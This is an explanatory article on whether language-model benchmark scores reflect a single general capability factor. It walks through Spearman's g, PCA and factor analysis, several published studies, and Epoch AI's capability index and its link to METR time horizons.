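# Evidence for a general capability factor across language model benchmarks

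## The claim, and the statistics needed to judge it

Language models are AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text and then refine to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Developers and outside researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions or a collection of faults in real software to repair. A model that beats its predecessor on one benchmark tends to beat it on most of the others, including benchmarks that seem unrelated. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, starts from this odd pattern. Google's release of Gemini 3 included a table showing the model with the best score on nineteen diverse benchmarks, and such tables are now common.

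A more recent case is Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports the company's figures. The score on FrontierSWE v2, a test of software engineering, rose from 56.3% for Fable 5.1 to 69.9%. On RoboDojo, where the model controls a simulated two-armed robot, it rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* has a table of ten benchmarks, ranging from web research to reading charts, and the new model beats Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 on all of them. It does not lead on every benchmark, since Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is slightly better at automating business workflows. The gains are broad, although a company chooses which benchmarks go into its launch table.

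Some people draw a large conclusion from this breadth. If one general ability lies behind all the scores, then the tasks that AI systems still fail should fall along with the rest, and a few stubborn tasks will not hold up the automation of whole jobs. Reconstructed step by step, the reasoning runs:

1. Scores on different benchmarks correlate across models, so that a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others.
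2. A single factor accounts for most of that correlation.
3. The factor rises as developers put in more computing power and more development effort.
4. The tasks that models still fail depend on the same factor.
5. Models will therefore solve those tasks at about the same time.
6. Automation will therefore not stall on a few tasks.

Anyone with a good table of scores can check steps 1 and 2, and checking step 3 takes only some further data on how developers made the models. Step 4 is a different kind of claim because it extends a pattern found among tasks that some models can do to tasks that none can do yet. Step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone, since two tasks can draw on the same ability but require very different amounts of it. Step 6 also assumes that the work no benchmark covers behaves like the work they do cover. Epoch AI, whose data support the first two steps, leaves open whether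 one ability or many separately trained abilities produce the pattern.

### Correlation, from schoolboys to models

Steps 1 and 2 use a score matrix, a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The invented example below has four models and three benchmarks, with scores in per cent.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 60 |
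| C | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| D | 70 | 80 | 90 |

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two columns move together. The mathematics average is 40, and the four models' scores differ from it by −20, −20, +10 and +30. The reading average is 70, and the same models' scores differ from it by −30, −10, +20 and +20. Multiplying each model's two differences and adding the results gives 600 + 200 + 200 + 600 = 1,600. The correlation is this total divided by the square root of the product of the two columns' summed squared differences. Both sums happen to be 1,800, so r is 1,600/1,800, or 0.89. A value of 1 means the two columns rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. The other two pairs of columns in the table both have a correlation of 0.83.

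In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published the same exercise on people in *General Intelligence*. He had examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics from a preparatory school. He added a music ranking and a test of his own, in which the boys heard two tones and wrote down which was higher. The fifteen correlations among these six measures were all positive, ranging from 0.40 for music with pitch discrimination to 0.83 for classics with French.

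Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests in a battery correlates positively across the test-takers, a positive manifold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this definition to language models and requires that at least five models have scores on both tests of a pair. The invented table has only four models, so it does not meet this condition. The condition matters because real score matrices have many missing scores. Krakauer's matrix covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of its cells contain scores.

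Spearman also found that classics had the highest correlations with the other subjects, followed by French, and that the order was almost the same whichever measure he compared the subjects with, including music. A single shared influence would produce this ranking if it affected each subject to a different degree. He concluded that dissimilar branches of intellectual activity correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", but he did not discuss in the paper what this function might be. Later psychologists call it the general factor, or g. After correcting for measurement error, Spearman put the correlation with general intelligence at 0.99 for classics and 0.70 for music. The square of each correlation is the share of the differences between pupils that the common function accounts for. In music, it accounts for 49%, and the other 51% is specific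 to music.

His paper also contains two warnings that apply to models. The first is that a correlation allows for exceptions. Spearman reported that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually, but he saw no conflict with his theory, because a correlation measures a tendency and even lets one estimate how common exceptions will be. The second warning comes from 36 children at a village school, where the correlation between pitch discrimination and intelligence was initially −0.25. After he corrected for measurement error and the children's ages, it became +0.41. Spearman thought the sample was too small to prove much beyond the danger of ignoring such outside influences. For language models, release date is the counterpart of age. As Krakauer points out, early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, and this alone raises the correlations.

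Researchers have since found Spearman's pattern in many cultures and in several other species. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) put the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and say the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. These figures are the natural comparison for language models, whose benchmark scores generally correlate more strongly. Researchers still dispute what produces g in people. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, a statistic, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that would explain the statistic if it existed.

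### Components and factors

In step 2 of the argument, one factor lies behind the correlations. Researchers look for it with two methods, which often give similar results but answer slightly different questions.

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes the table using weighted sums of the test scores, called components. Analysts usually start by rescaling every test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, where variance measures how widely scores spread. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most from model to model, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. The second captures the most remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as tests. One component will be the largest even in random data, so careful analysts run the same procedure on random tables of the same shape and trust only components with more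 variance than their random counterparts.

For the invented table the first component has weights of 0.58, 0.57 and 0.58, so it is very nearly the plain average of the three scores. It takes 90% of the variance. The weights look modest only because of the rule about their squares. With twelve equally important tests each weight would be 0.29, and a published weight of 0.3 is therefore no sign of a weak link. The more telling number is a test's loading, which expresses how strongly the test's scores move with the component or factor. For rescaled tests it is simply the correlation between the two, and in the invented table it is about 0.96 for mathematics and reading and 0.94 for coding. (Some papers, Krakauer's among them, use the word "loading" for the weights, so it is worth checking which of the two a table contains.)

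A model's residual on a test is the difference between its actual score and the score its general level predicts. Model B averages 43 over the three tests, ten points below the average of all four models. A model at that level should score about 30 in mathematics and 40 in coding. Model B scores 20 and 50, so its residuals are −10 in mathematics and +10 in coding. Its general score alone would not reveal this slight relative strength in coding.

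The size of the first component follows almost directly from the correlations. Suppose that K tests all correlate with each other at the same value r. Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so the total is K. No test deserves more weight than any other, so each gets a weight of 1/√K. The variance of the weighted sum is then the sum of all the entries in the correlation table, divided by K. The table has K ones on its diagonal and K(K − 1) entries equal to r, so this variance comes to 1 + (K − 1)r. Dividing by the total gives the first component's share:

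share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With 12 tests and r = 0.73, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12 = 9.03/12, or about 75%. When the correlations are unequal, using their average for r gives a minimum, because PCA uses the weights that explain the most variance, and these may not be equal. For one group of seven models on four tests, Krakauer reports an average correlation of 0.73 and a first component of 80%, which matches the formula. For a later group, the average is 0.43 and the first component is 64%, above the minimum of 57%. That second group has only four models, so the figures are more useful as a check on the arithmetic than as evidence about AI.

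The formula also shows why a percentage means little without the number of tests. Three tests with no correlation would still give a first component of 33%. At r = 0.73, the share is 80% with four tests and 75% with twelve, and it falls towards 73% as more tests are added, even though the tests are just as closely related. "One dimension explains most of the variance" therefore largely means that the average correlation is high. Step 2 is not a wholly separate finding from step 1, but it does add that no second or third dimension is comparable in size to the first.

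Factor analysis models each score as the sum of a shared part, equal to the test's loading times the factor, and a part specific to that test, which includes measurement error. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests must equal the product of their loadings, so we can calculate the loadings from the correlations in the invented table. The squared loading for mathematics is its correlation with coding times its correlation with reading, divided by the correlation between coding and reading: 0.83 × 0.89/0.83 = 0.89. The squared loading is also 0.89 for reading, and it is 0.78 for coding. The average of the three squared loadings is 0.85, or 85%.

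So the same twelve scores yield 90% by PCA and 85% by factor analysis, and neither figure is a mistake. The first component is a sum of the test scores, so it includes each score's specific part and error. Factor analysis excludes those parts before calculating the share. When all the correlations equal r, the factor's share is exactly r, so the 12-test example would give 73% where PCA gives 75%. The gap is wider with fewer tests. Four tests at the same correlation would give 73% by factor analysis and 80% by PCA.

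The first component and the general factor can differ more when the analyst allows more than one factor. If four tests in a battery are mathematical, the first component will absorb some of what only those four have in common, whereas a factor analysis can assign it to a separate mathematics factor and leave less for the general one. Researchers who study people routinely assume such narrower factors. Ilić and Gignac describe a standard model with around 16 of these group-level abilities beneath g. A comparison between people and language models should therefore use the same statistic for both, either the first component or the general factor.

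### Differences between models, and distance from mastery

All these percentages describe how models differ from one another, not how much any model can do. Dividing every mathematics score in the invented table by ten, for example, would give the four models scores of 2, 2, 5 and 7%. The best model would go from solving most of the mathematics test to failing nearly all of it. But every correlation would stay the same, because correlations don't depend on the scale of the scores, and the first component would still account for 90% of the variance.

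For the same reason, a general factor can appear among weak test-takers as well as strong ones. Ilić and Gignac note that it appears in people at every level of ability, and they distinguish this meaning of general intelligence from the more common use of "artificial general intelligence" to mean human-level AI. Language models could therefore show a strong general factor even if all of them were poor at most of what people do for a living.

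The difficulty is greater for step 4. If we add to the table a fourth test on which all four models score zero, its scores have no variance, so its correlation with the other tests is undefined and PCA has to leave it out. The same happens at the top of the scale, where Krakauer treats a benchmark as useless for factor analysis once the leading models bunch near its ceiling. This leaves tests of intermediate difficulty, on which some models do clearly better than others. A task that every model fails outright contributes nothing to the general factor, and the strength of the factor is not direct evidence about whether that task depends on it.

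Partial success in mathematics does not show when high scores will follow, either. In the altered table, mathematics and reading still correlate at 0.89, although the best model scores 90% in reading and 7% in mathematics. A correlation does not show how much further the general level has to rise or how quickly it is rising, and both are needed to predict when mathematics will also reach 90%.

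## How strongly benchmark scores correlate

Researchers have applied Spearman's method to language models several times since 2023, and almost every correlation they report is positive. They agree less on the number of factors, with estimates ranging from one to eight. Much of that disagreement comes from which tests they chose and how they ran the factor analysis.

### Three factors, then one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023, using scores from HELM, a public collection of results on language tests. Nine of the models are versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and eight come from Cohere. They kept 27 of HELM's 34 tasks, including news summaries, school mathematics and questions about a passage of text. They dropped tasks with many missing scores and a few with no clear link to a cognitive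 ability.

The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56. At least two were slightly negative, so the tasks do not quite form a positive manifold, in which all correlations are positive. A procedure that weighs statistical fit against simplicity suggested three factors, which Burnell and colleagues allowed to correlate. They named the factors comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Language modelling here means predicting the next piece of a text, which developers first train these models to do. The three factors together account for 82% of the variance, which differs from the sum of the separate figures because of rounding. Burnell and colleagues conclude that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic".

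The sample is small for this kind of analysis, and the three-factor model fits the scores poorly. It scores 0.70 on a common index of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues therefore ran a second, Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, and it sorted the tasks into nearly the same three groups. A bigger worry is that the reasoning factor largely separates two models from the rest. Two versions of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, score 3.6 and 3.1 on it, in units of roughly one standard deviation. The next model scores 1.0, and the remaining 26 lie between −0.6 and 0.6.

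The language modelling factor reflects a real trade-off between abilities. Models with instruction tuning tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), because the tuning moves a model away from predicting ordinary text and towards giving useful answers. Studies that don't test next-word prediction can't detect this trade-off, and most later studies don't test it.

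Three factors can also coexist with a general one. Burnell and colleagues' factors correlate positively, at 0.51 for comprehension with reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension with language modelling and 0.22 for reasoning with language modelling. If a single general factor explained these correlations, the calculation used on the invented table would give loadings of about 1.0 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling, though with 29 models these estimates are very rough. The average correlation between benchmark scores, 0.56, also means that the first principal component explains at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58%, of the variance. Reporting a large general component from a PCA of the same scores would therefore have been as correct as reporting three factors.

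Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, did report one, with far more models. The scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that then had 1,232 models and 60 tests. Of these tests, 57 were subject sections of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that ranges from high-school history to professional medicine. Most questions offer four answers, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. Ilić kept only tests on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more. This left 22 tests by the paper's count, although its table of loadings lists 23.

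The average correlation was 0.84, and one factor accounted for 85% of the variance. Adding a second factor raised the total only to 87%. Most tests had loadings above 0.9. The lowest loading, 0.57, was for TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Ilić then analysed 88 other models on the ten tests of GLUE, an older set of language exercises, and found the same average correlation and the same share of variance for one factor. Ilić also drew two separate sets of ten tests at random, extracted a factor from each and compared the models' scores on the two factors. Over 100 such draws, the scores correlated at 0.99 on average.

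Nearly all the leaderboard tests behind these very high numbers are sections of one exam, MMLU, and share a single format. We should expect a model's scores in marketing and world religions to rise and fall together, because both depend on general reading and on handling multiple-choice questions. The random draws come from the same pool, so their agreement shows that sections of MMLU are interchangeable but is little evidence about wider abilities. Ilić also did not screen the models. At least three of the 25 that the paper lists as a random sample are variants of Llama 2, so the number of independent cases is well below 1,232.

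### A planned model that failed

For their 2024 paper, Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed 3,271 near-copies, which left 591. They also chose their 12 tests more deliberately. Nine consist of MMLU questions, and the other three are GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and WinoGrande (filling a gap in an ambiguous sentence). All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, from 0.35 to 0.99, with an average of 0.73.

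That average covers five mathematical tests and seven tests of language or knowledge. Averaging the correlations in the published table by type gives 0.91 among the language and knowledge tests, some of which are nearly duplicates, and 0.64 between those tests and the mathematical ones. The lower figure is the better measure of how closely different kinds of ability go together, and it is still high. The mathematical tests correlate with one another no more strongly, also at 0.64, so the table gives no evidence of a separate mathematical ability, although some of these tests are short and therefore less reliable.

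Following the standard theory of human abilities, Ilić and Gignac expected a general factor above four narrower ones: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. The model they had planned gave negative values for the variance that two of the four narrower factors do not share with the general factor. A variance cannot be negative, so the solution had no sensible interpretation.

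They then explored the data and found that a single factor fitted badly and two factors fitted little better. They settled on a bifactor model, in which every test loads on the general factor and some also load on a narrower one, in this case covering knowledge and reading. They also let the tests in three pairs correlate beyond what the factors explained. They chose two of the pairs because their tests correlated so highly, and the third because the fit statistics indicated that it would improve the model. This version fitted acceptably, although one of the four measures of fit still missed the threshold they had set.

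Ilić and Gignac shaped their final factor model on the same 591 language models that they used to judge it, so its good fit is only weak confirmation. Such exploration is normal when a plan fails. The exact share of the general factor depends on these choices, as does the claim that there is one narrower factor rather than four, but the positive correlations do not.

In the bifactor model the general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac also report an omega hierarchical of 0.94. This statistic concerns the total score, the sum over all tests. If we rank models by their total, omega hierarchical is the share of the variance in that total that comes from the general factor. The remainder comes from narrower factors, from what is specific to single tests and from error:

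omega hierarchical = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total score

The general factor's share of the variance in the total score is normally larger than its share in single tests, because the parts specific to each test partly cancel when the scores are added up, while the general part accumulates. A share of 0.94 would make the total score an almost pure measure of the general factor. Ilić and Gignac contrast this figure with values in the mid to high 0.80s for people.

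The paper's other figures suggest a lower value. The squared loadings sum to 7.87, so with 12 tests the square of the summed loadings is at most 12 × 7.87, or about 94. For rescaled tests, the variance of the total score is the sum of all entries in the correlation table, about 108. Dividing 94 by 108 gives an upper limit of 0.87. Rounding is too small to explain the difference, and 0.87 would put the models inside the human range instead of above it. The total score would still mostly reflect the general factor, but this contrast with people is doubtful.

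The contrast in correlations is firmer, at 0.73 for models against 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Ilić and Gignac offer several reasons for it. One is reliability, meaning how consistently a test measures. Unreliable tests correlate less because part of each score is noise. Their tests have a median reliability of 0.97 and a median of 300 questions, more than a person could answer without tiring. Models' scores also don't vary with day-to-day changes in mood or alertness. The subtests of a widely used adult intelligence test have an average reliability of 0.88 according to its manual, and probably nearer 0.75 to 0.80 in practice.

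We can estimate how much this matters by dividing each correlation by the reliability of the two tests, assuming it is the same for both. This gives the correlation that error-free tests would have. With a reliability of 0.88, the human correlations rise to between 0.51 and 0.57. With 0.75 to 0.80, they rise to between 0.56 and 0.67. The same correction raises the correlation for models from 0.73 to 0.75. Reliability therefore explains only part of the gap between humans and models, though perhaps more than half. Ilić and Gignac's own check supports this, since the six shortest tests in their battery still correlate at 0.63.

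They also concede that their battery is narrow. It has no tests of short-term memory or processing speed, and no spatial tests, which any full assessment of human intelligence would include. Similar tests correlate more strongly, so these omissions probably inflate the general factor. For a fairer comparison, they cite the verbal subtests of the same adult intelligence scales, which correlate at 0.55 to 0.60 in people. Correcting for reliability would bring that range close to the models' figure, and even uncorrected it is near the 0.64 correlation between the battery's mathematical tests and the rest. The evidence that models are more uniform than people is therefore weaker than it appears from the headline numbers.

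### Wider and newer tests

The largest number of factors comes from the widest set of tasks. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks, using three different prompts for each task and averaging the results. Of these tasks, 25 ask the model to choose an answer and 19 ask it to write one, with another language model as the marker. The factor analysis produced eight factors, which the paper calls skills:

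- general language understanding
- fine-grained entailment and bias (whether one sentence follows from another, and whether answers rely on stereotypes)
- reading and summarising long documents
- truthful writing that follows instructions
- specialised knowledge, such as medicine and law
- social and ethical judgement
- precision, in summaries and in calculation
- graduate-level scientific and legal reasoning

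The eight uncorrelated skills that Maimon and colleagues found are not evidence against a general factor, because their method would have hidden one. Analysts rotate factors to make them easier to interpret, which doesn't change how well the factors fit the data. They used varimax, a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated and divides the shared variance among them. Ilić rejected such rotations in 2023 because they make it mathematically impossible to extract a general factor. The eight skills are still a legitimate way to describe the scores, and perhaps a more useful one for choosing a model.

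The count of eight skills is uncertain. Maimon and colleagues kept factors that carry more variance than a single test, and they aimed to cover 85% of the total variance. The first rule is lenient with so few models. In a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, the largest component would typically carry as much variance as about three tests, and more than ten components would pass the rule. The evidence for social and ethical judgement as a skill is especially weak, as its strongest loading is only 0.38.

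Maimon and colleagues tested the stability of their solution more thoroughly than the earlier studies. When they removed 30% of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared in nearly the same position, and leaving out a single task barely moved them. When they used six or seven factors instead, some of the skills merged or vanished. The solution held up less well for newer models. They fitted the factors to 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones. The normalised error was 0.10 for the earlier models and 0.32 to 0.42 for the newer ones. They interpret this as movement within the same structure, but an error at least three times as large could equally mean that the structure is changing.

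Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. These benchmarks are much closer to the ones developers now quote when they launch a model. They include graduate science questions, competition mathematics, programming, questions about long documents, command-line tasks and customer service conversations. A comparison with random data again supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The loadings range from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test, and imply an average correlation between benchmarks of about 0.75.

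This is better evidence for a general factor than Ilić's 85%, even though the percentage is lower, because the tasks differ in format as well as subject. Answering a physics question, for example, is superficially very different from operating a command line. Haznitrama and colleagues regard the result partly as a fault in the benchmarks, since many of them measure the same thing. They wrote the paper to introduce tests of abilities that ordinary benchmarks miss. Their ten benchmarks still leave out much of what people do, including anything that depends on images.

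In one of two analyses, Epoch AI compared benchmarks pair by pair using rank correlations, which use only the order of the models, not the distances between their scores. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI also separated pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, from pairs in different categories. One group has a median of 0.79 and the other 0.68, but the write-up is inconsistent about which is which. One would expect pairs in the same category to have the higher median. In either case, the median for pairs in different categories is at least 0.68, so the correlation is not confined to tests of the same subject. The write-up also gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.

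Epoch AI's other analysis, a PCA, has a first component that explains only about half the variance. This is hard to reconcile with a median correlation of 0.73, because a first component of 50% means that the average correlation in the table is below 0.50, however many benchmarks there are. Medians can differ from averages, and rank correlations from ordinary ones, but rarely by so much. The two results must describe differently constructed tables. A pairwise correlation needs only the models with scores on both benchmarks, whereas PCA needs a table without gaps.

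### Why the percentages are not comparable

| Study | Data | Method | Typical correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Factor analysis, correlated factors | 0.56 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić | 1,232 models, 22 tests | Factor analysis | 0.84 | One factor, 85% |
| Ilić, second sample | 88 models, 10 tests | Factor analysis | 0.84 | One factor, 85% |
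| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Bifactor model, after exploration | 0.73 | General factor 65.6%, plus one narrower factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Factor analysis, uncorrelated factors | – | Eight factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | 0.75 (from the loadings) | One factor, 75% |
| Epoch AI, pairs | 15 or 17 benchmarks | Rank correlations | 0.73 (median) | – |
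| Epoch AI, PCA | Epoch AI's benchmark scores | PCA | below 0.50 (from the share) | First component about 50% |

The percentages in the last column fall from 85% to 50% partly because the studies used different methods. The first component of Ilić and Gignac's correlations would explain at least 75% of the variance, but their general factor explains 65.6% because the bifactor model assigns some of the shared variance to knowledge and reading. About half of the drop from Ilić's 85% to this 65.6% therefore comes from the change of statistic, and the rest comes from lower correlations.

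The average correlation is a better basis for comparison. If each study had run PCA on 12 tests that all correlated at its average, the first component would explain 60% of the variance for Burnell and colleagues, 75% for Ilić and Gignac, 77% for Haznitrama and colleagues and 85% for Ilić. The share rises with the similarity of the tests at the two extremes, from Burnell and colleagues, who mixed reasoning problems with raw text prediction, to Ilić, whose leaderboard battery is almost entirely one exam.

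The way missing scores are filled in can raise or lower the correlations. Ilić filled gaps with the test's average, but only 0.02% of the cells were missing, too few to matter. Other tables, including Krakauer's, have many more gaps. If half the scores on every benchmark are missing at random, filling each gap with that benchmark's average cuts every correlation to about half its true value, so 0.73 becomes 0.37. Predicting each missing score from the model's other scores instead makes the correlations too high, because the filled cells follow the general pattern exactly. When many cells are filled in, the share of variance explained by a general factor therefore depends partly on the filling method.

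The correlation between tests also depends on the range of models sampled. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.84, and a new sample has half the spread in general level but the same differences specific to each test. The shared variance drops to a quarter, from 0.84 to 0.21, while the specific variance stays at 0.16. The correlation falls to 0.21/0.37, or 0.57, even though the tests are the same. Ilić's leaderboard sample ranged from models with 1 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to models with 180 billion, so one would expect high correlations.

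## Building one capability score, and how it follows compute

Gaps in the score matrix are a serious problem for comparing models over several years, because models from different years rarely have scores on the same tests. Running every test on every model would not help much. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that GPT-2 and its predecessor GPT would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both do so well on WinoGrande that the test could hardly separate them.

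Estimating the difficulty of every benchmark together with the capability of every model puts both on one scale. Epoch AI uses this method to give each model a single capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results come in.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

The method uses the same equation for every model and every benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, a model two units above it 88%, and a model one unit below it 27%. If the slope is 3, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 95%, and a model one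 unit below it 5%. Benchmarks whose tasks are all about equally hard have steep slopes, because a model that can do one of the tasks can usually do most of the others.

The equation also lets us compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, so it and the hard test both lie two units above the old model. The newest model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above the newer model and three units above the old one.

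Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after dropping models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Even so, only 19% of the model-benchmark pairs have a score. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit has 253 free parameters, with about five scores for each.

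The benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. The predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Only the differences between models are therefore meaningful, and a model with an ECI of 150 is not "15% more capable" than one with an ECI of 130.

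The table below gives the estimated capability of six OpenAI models on the original scale. The other two columns, calculated from these estimates, give the WinoGrande score that the equation predicts and a time horizon, a measure explained further down.

| Model | Capability | Predicted WinoGrande score | Predicted time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% | 7 minutes |
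| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% | 23 minutes |
| o1 (high effort) | 2.28 | 91% | 46 minutes |
| o3 (high effort) | 2.51 | 92% | 108 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 93% | 181 minutes |

The method is closely related to item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate a person's ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. The main difference is that item response theory works with single questions, while Ho and colleagues use a benchmark's overall score, because many developers publish nothing more detailed. A drawback of using overall scores is that if someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered them separately, it would count roughly twice without adding any new information about the models.

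The difficulty estimates are also less certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Nearly all models score close to zero on them, and the curve is almost flat there, so a large change in difficulty barely alters the predicted score. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

### What the fit can and cannot show

The equation contains only one capability number per model, so the fit will return a single dimension whatever the scores look like. If models had two unrelated abilities, the result would be some average of the two. Evidence for a general factor therefore comes from the size of the errors, not from the existence of a single ECI scale. Large errors would show that one number is not enough. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do, and that they chose it for simplicity.

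R², the share of the variance in a benchmark's scores that the predictions account for, averages 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. So one number per model accounts for most of the differences between models' scores on a typical well-covered benchmark. The rest comes from real specialisation, such as Claude models doing better on coding than predicted, and from differences in how people ran the tests. Many of the scores come from outside sources that did not use the same software and instructions for every model.

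These figures overstate the result for two reasons. The predicted scores are the same ones that determined the capabilities, so the figures describe known results rather than forecast new ones. The models also span several years of rapid progress, and that wide range raises the share, as it did on Ilić's leaderboard.

A better test is to compare the capability score with something that was not part of the fit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a person, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both measures and used about 60% of them to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon. They kept the other 40% to check it. The R² was 0.85, and the line corresponds to

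time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Both measures have risen with release date, which alone would make them correlate. But scores on single benchmarks have risen too, and most of them predict the time horizon less well than the capability score does. Of the 38 benchmarks, 18 shared enough models with METR's data for a comparison, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, and a high value is easy to get with so few. SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, had a negative R², meaning that its predictions were worse than guessing the average. This is surprising because METR's tasks are largely about software. A broad average of many benchmarks therefore seems to contain information that few single benchmarks do, although the samples are small and differ between benchmarks.

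Among models that led the field when they were released, Ho and colleagues find that capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). We can convert this roughly into ECI points using the two models that fix the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The paper lists GPT-5 at 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice, at 1.81 for the June 2024 version and 1.97 for the October version. Capability therefore grew by about 13 points a year using the June version, or 16 using the October version. Under the formula that relates capability to METR's time horizon, growth of 0.55 units a year makes the horizon 7.6 times as long each year. The horizon then doubles about every four months, although the paper's main text gives five.

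Ho and colleagues also tested whether the growth rate had changed, and found that it nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, their method is prone to false positives. When they ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it produced a false positive 38% of the time on average.

### What one point is worth

Any statement about the speed of progress assumes that a unit means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that nothing in the data supports this. The units come from the logistic curve, under which a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is one unit of progress and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. Ho and colleagues chose that curve because it is conventional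 and roughly matches how scores rise.

A different curve would give different units, and the scores don't determine which curve is right. Lewis cites Ho and colleagues' own comparison of the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The two fitted almost equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the line.

The three columns in the table of OpenAI models come from the same numbers and rank the models in the same order, but they show different patterns of progress. In capability units, progress looks steady, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (0.49) is almost as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 (0.56). In time horizons, progress seems to accelerate sharply, since the first step is 19 minutes and the second is 158 minutes, more than eight times as large. In predicted WinoGrande scores, progress seems to slow, since the second step is smaller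 than the first.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the broad trend, since the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. The larger worry is the benchmarks, which people design to separate the models of the day. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which developers also began to train their models for. If such tests make up a growing share of the index, the scores of models that are good at them will rise faster, even if their other abilities improve at the old rate. This change in the tests could partly explain the apparent acceleration of 2024.

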